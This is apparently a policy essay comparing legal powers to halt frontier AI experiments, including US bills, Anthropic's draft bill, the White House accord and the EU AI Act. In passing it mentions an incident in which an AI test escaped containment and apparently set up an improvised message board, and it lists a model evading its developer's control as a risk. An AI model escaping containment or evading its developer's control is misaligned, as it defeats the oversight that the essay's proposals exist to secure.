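The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. It covered the largest developers and required independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's training as well as its releases, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident would count even if no harm occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

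In these respects the bill came closer than the AI Kill Switch Act to giving the government power over a frontier experiment. It may still have been weak on tests that escape containment. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August one congressman wanted to add language about containing models because of the Hugging Face incident.

An earlier draft gave courts a bigger role. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, it would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a judge to block a product that an independent verifier had found too dangerous to release. A judge is harder for a president to influence than a cabinet secretary, but has less technical knowledge and usually needs more time. One could combine the two by letting the Secretary order a stop for a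 few days and requiring court approval for a longer one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by December. All three would make a new regulator in the Commerce Department responsible for having models evaluated, and would allow the government to block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model could be released. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

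When a regulator must approve a model's release, the default is to stop, because the model stays inside the company until the regulator agrees. A review with a deadline can make release the default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which federal evaluators would have to test each model but could not block it, and developers could go ahead if the evaluators ran out of time. An understaffed agency would then let dangerous models through, whereas under a licensing system it would delay safe ones, which would give companies a reason to want it properly staffed.

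But a licensing requirement for releases doesn't cover training or internal tests, and it might even encourage a company to use a powerful model internally for longer while it waits for approval.

### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published as a discussion draft on 2 December, goes furthest in addressing this problem. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Companies would have to meet government safety standards. Regulators could also limit how fast a model's abilities grew or the resources used to develop it, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

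On-site evaluators could solve part of the information problem. A government evaluator who saw the same alerts as OpenAI's responders in June could have asked why the test was still running. But if evaluators can only test a finished model, they will miss whatever goes wrong during training, and the company will still decide which incidents to tell them about.

Government evaluators working inside an AI company may also come to see things as its staff do, as could the company's internal safety group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site, partly to keep them objective. AI evaluators would need similar rotation, and perhaps a ban on taking a job with the company soon afterwards. But few people understand frontier training, and strict rules would leave fewer of them available as evaluators.

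*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power for "serious and immediate danger" that would be available almost at once. Most of the draft's other provisions would take 18 months to start, so companies would not have faced those duties until mid-2028 even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared. During those months, the government could order a stop but would have few evaluators to judge when one was needed.

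### A threshold proposed by a developer

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

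A threshold like this would have made the June order very hard to justify on the evidence Anthropic described. It might also have prevented the government from acting on the first signs of the Hugging Face break-in, because nothing about an improvised message board suggested $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" is the biggest problem, because officials who have to wait until a disaster is imminent will often have only hours left to act, and they are less able than the company to use that time.

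Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. The criticism is fair, though the present power is easy to use partly because it requires so little explanation. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic has just had its main products switched off, so it has good reason to want a strict test before that can happen again, but it also has a stake in the stop rule it is proposing.

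### The White House accord

On 29 September, while Congress debated, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord was voluntary but "morally binding". A White House body called the SI Force later gave the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

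The accord is voluntary, so it can't give the safety teams or the auditors legal authority to stop a run. A company could give its safety team the power to halt one, or give its auditor that power by contract, but nothing in the public descriptions of the accord suggests that it has to. The auditors will probably be in much the same position as METR. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Without a law, the board's influence over training would depend on how much the companies feared displeasing the president.

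Audits could still help indirectly. An auditor who checked whether a company had ever rehearsed an emergency shutdown would provide some of the proof that Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

### What the EU can order

The European Union already has a statute, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can evaluate a model and demand access to it and, if necessary, to its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

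The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company and can make any promises the company offers there binding. The dialogue gives officials a chance to correct their own mistakes before they stop anything, which Commerce apparently did not do in June. The Act sets no deadline for the process, so it suits a slow dispute over safeguards better than an emergency during an experiment. A company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but it normally has to comply unless the court suspends the decision.

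The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Once a company sells a model in Europe, it has to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that may come from the model's development, so the AI Office can ask how the model was trained. But the Office can't recall a model that nobody has released, and an experimental model that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California is largely outside the Office's authority.

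### Why a government might be the right body, and why it might not

Governments can compel a company to stop in a way that no committee or auditor can match. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but carried it out within hours, whereas it was free to withdraw its own promise to pause when that became inconvenient. Companies can lobby against a law, but they can't amend it eight days before it applies to them.

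A law can also bind competitors at the same time, which answers Anthropic's objection that a company that stops alone merely falls behind. In the earlier example, a pause by Anthropic alone reduced the combined risk from 5.9% to 5.0%. If an order halved both companies' risks, to 1% and 2%, the total would fall to

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 3.0%.

Only general rules have this advantage, and a government doesn't have to use them. The June order applied to one company, which said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things. A US law also would not bind developers in China, and American companies would say so whenever they faced a long pause.

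Twenty or more organisations signed a letter to the Senate in September asking that the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. ARI (2026) and the other groups behind the letter argued that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the companies' models could do. That is a good argument for giving officials access to the models before giving them the power to halt an experiment, because without access they would lack the insight to use that power well.

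Government officials would sometimes stop experiments unnecessarily and sometimes stop dangerous ones too late. An official who sees a jailbreak demonstration may order an unnecessary stop because they don't know that older models can do the same thing. An official who relies on the company's reports may not hear of a real danger until 72 hours or 15 days after the company notices it, which may itself take weeks. Once officials know of the danger, they can usually issue the order quickly enough.

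Political misuse is harder to prevent. A government that can shut down a company's main product on short notice, without giving reasons, can punish the company for anything. Even if officials never do this, executives may avoid criticising the government. The risk is much smaller if officials must publish their reasons and an independent court reviews them soon afterwards, with secret details shown only to the judge. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress, which is a start, but does not require the government to tell the public why it acted. In another September letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates complained that even the existing framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential.

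A government can also have a stake in continuing an experiment. It may want a model for its own military or intelligence agencies, or worry that a pause will help China. Newsday reported that Trump postponed signing the June executive order because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. An administration with that fear could easily stop a dangerous experiment too late. The bills that leave the decision to a single cabinet secretary provide no remedy if that secretary refuses to act.
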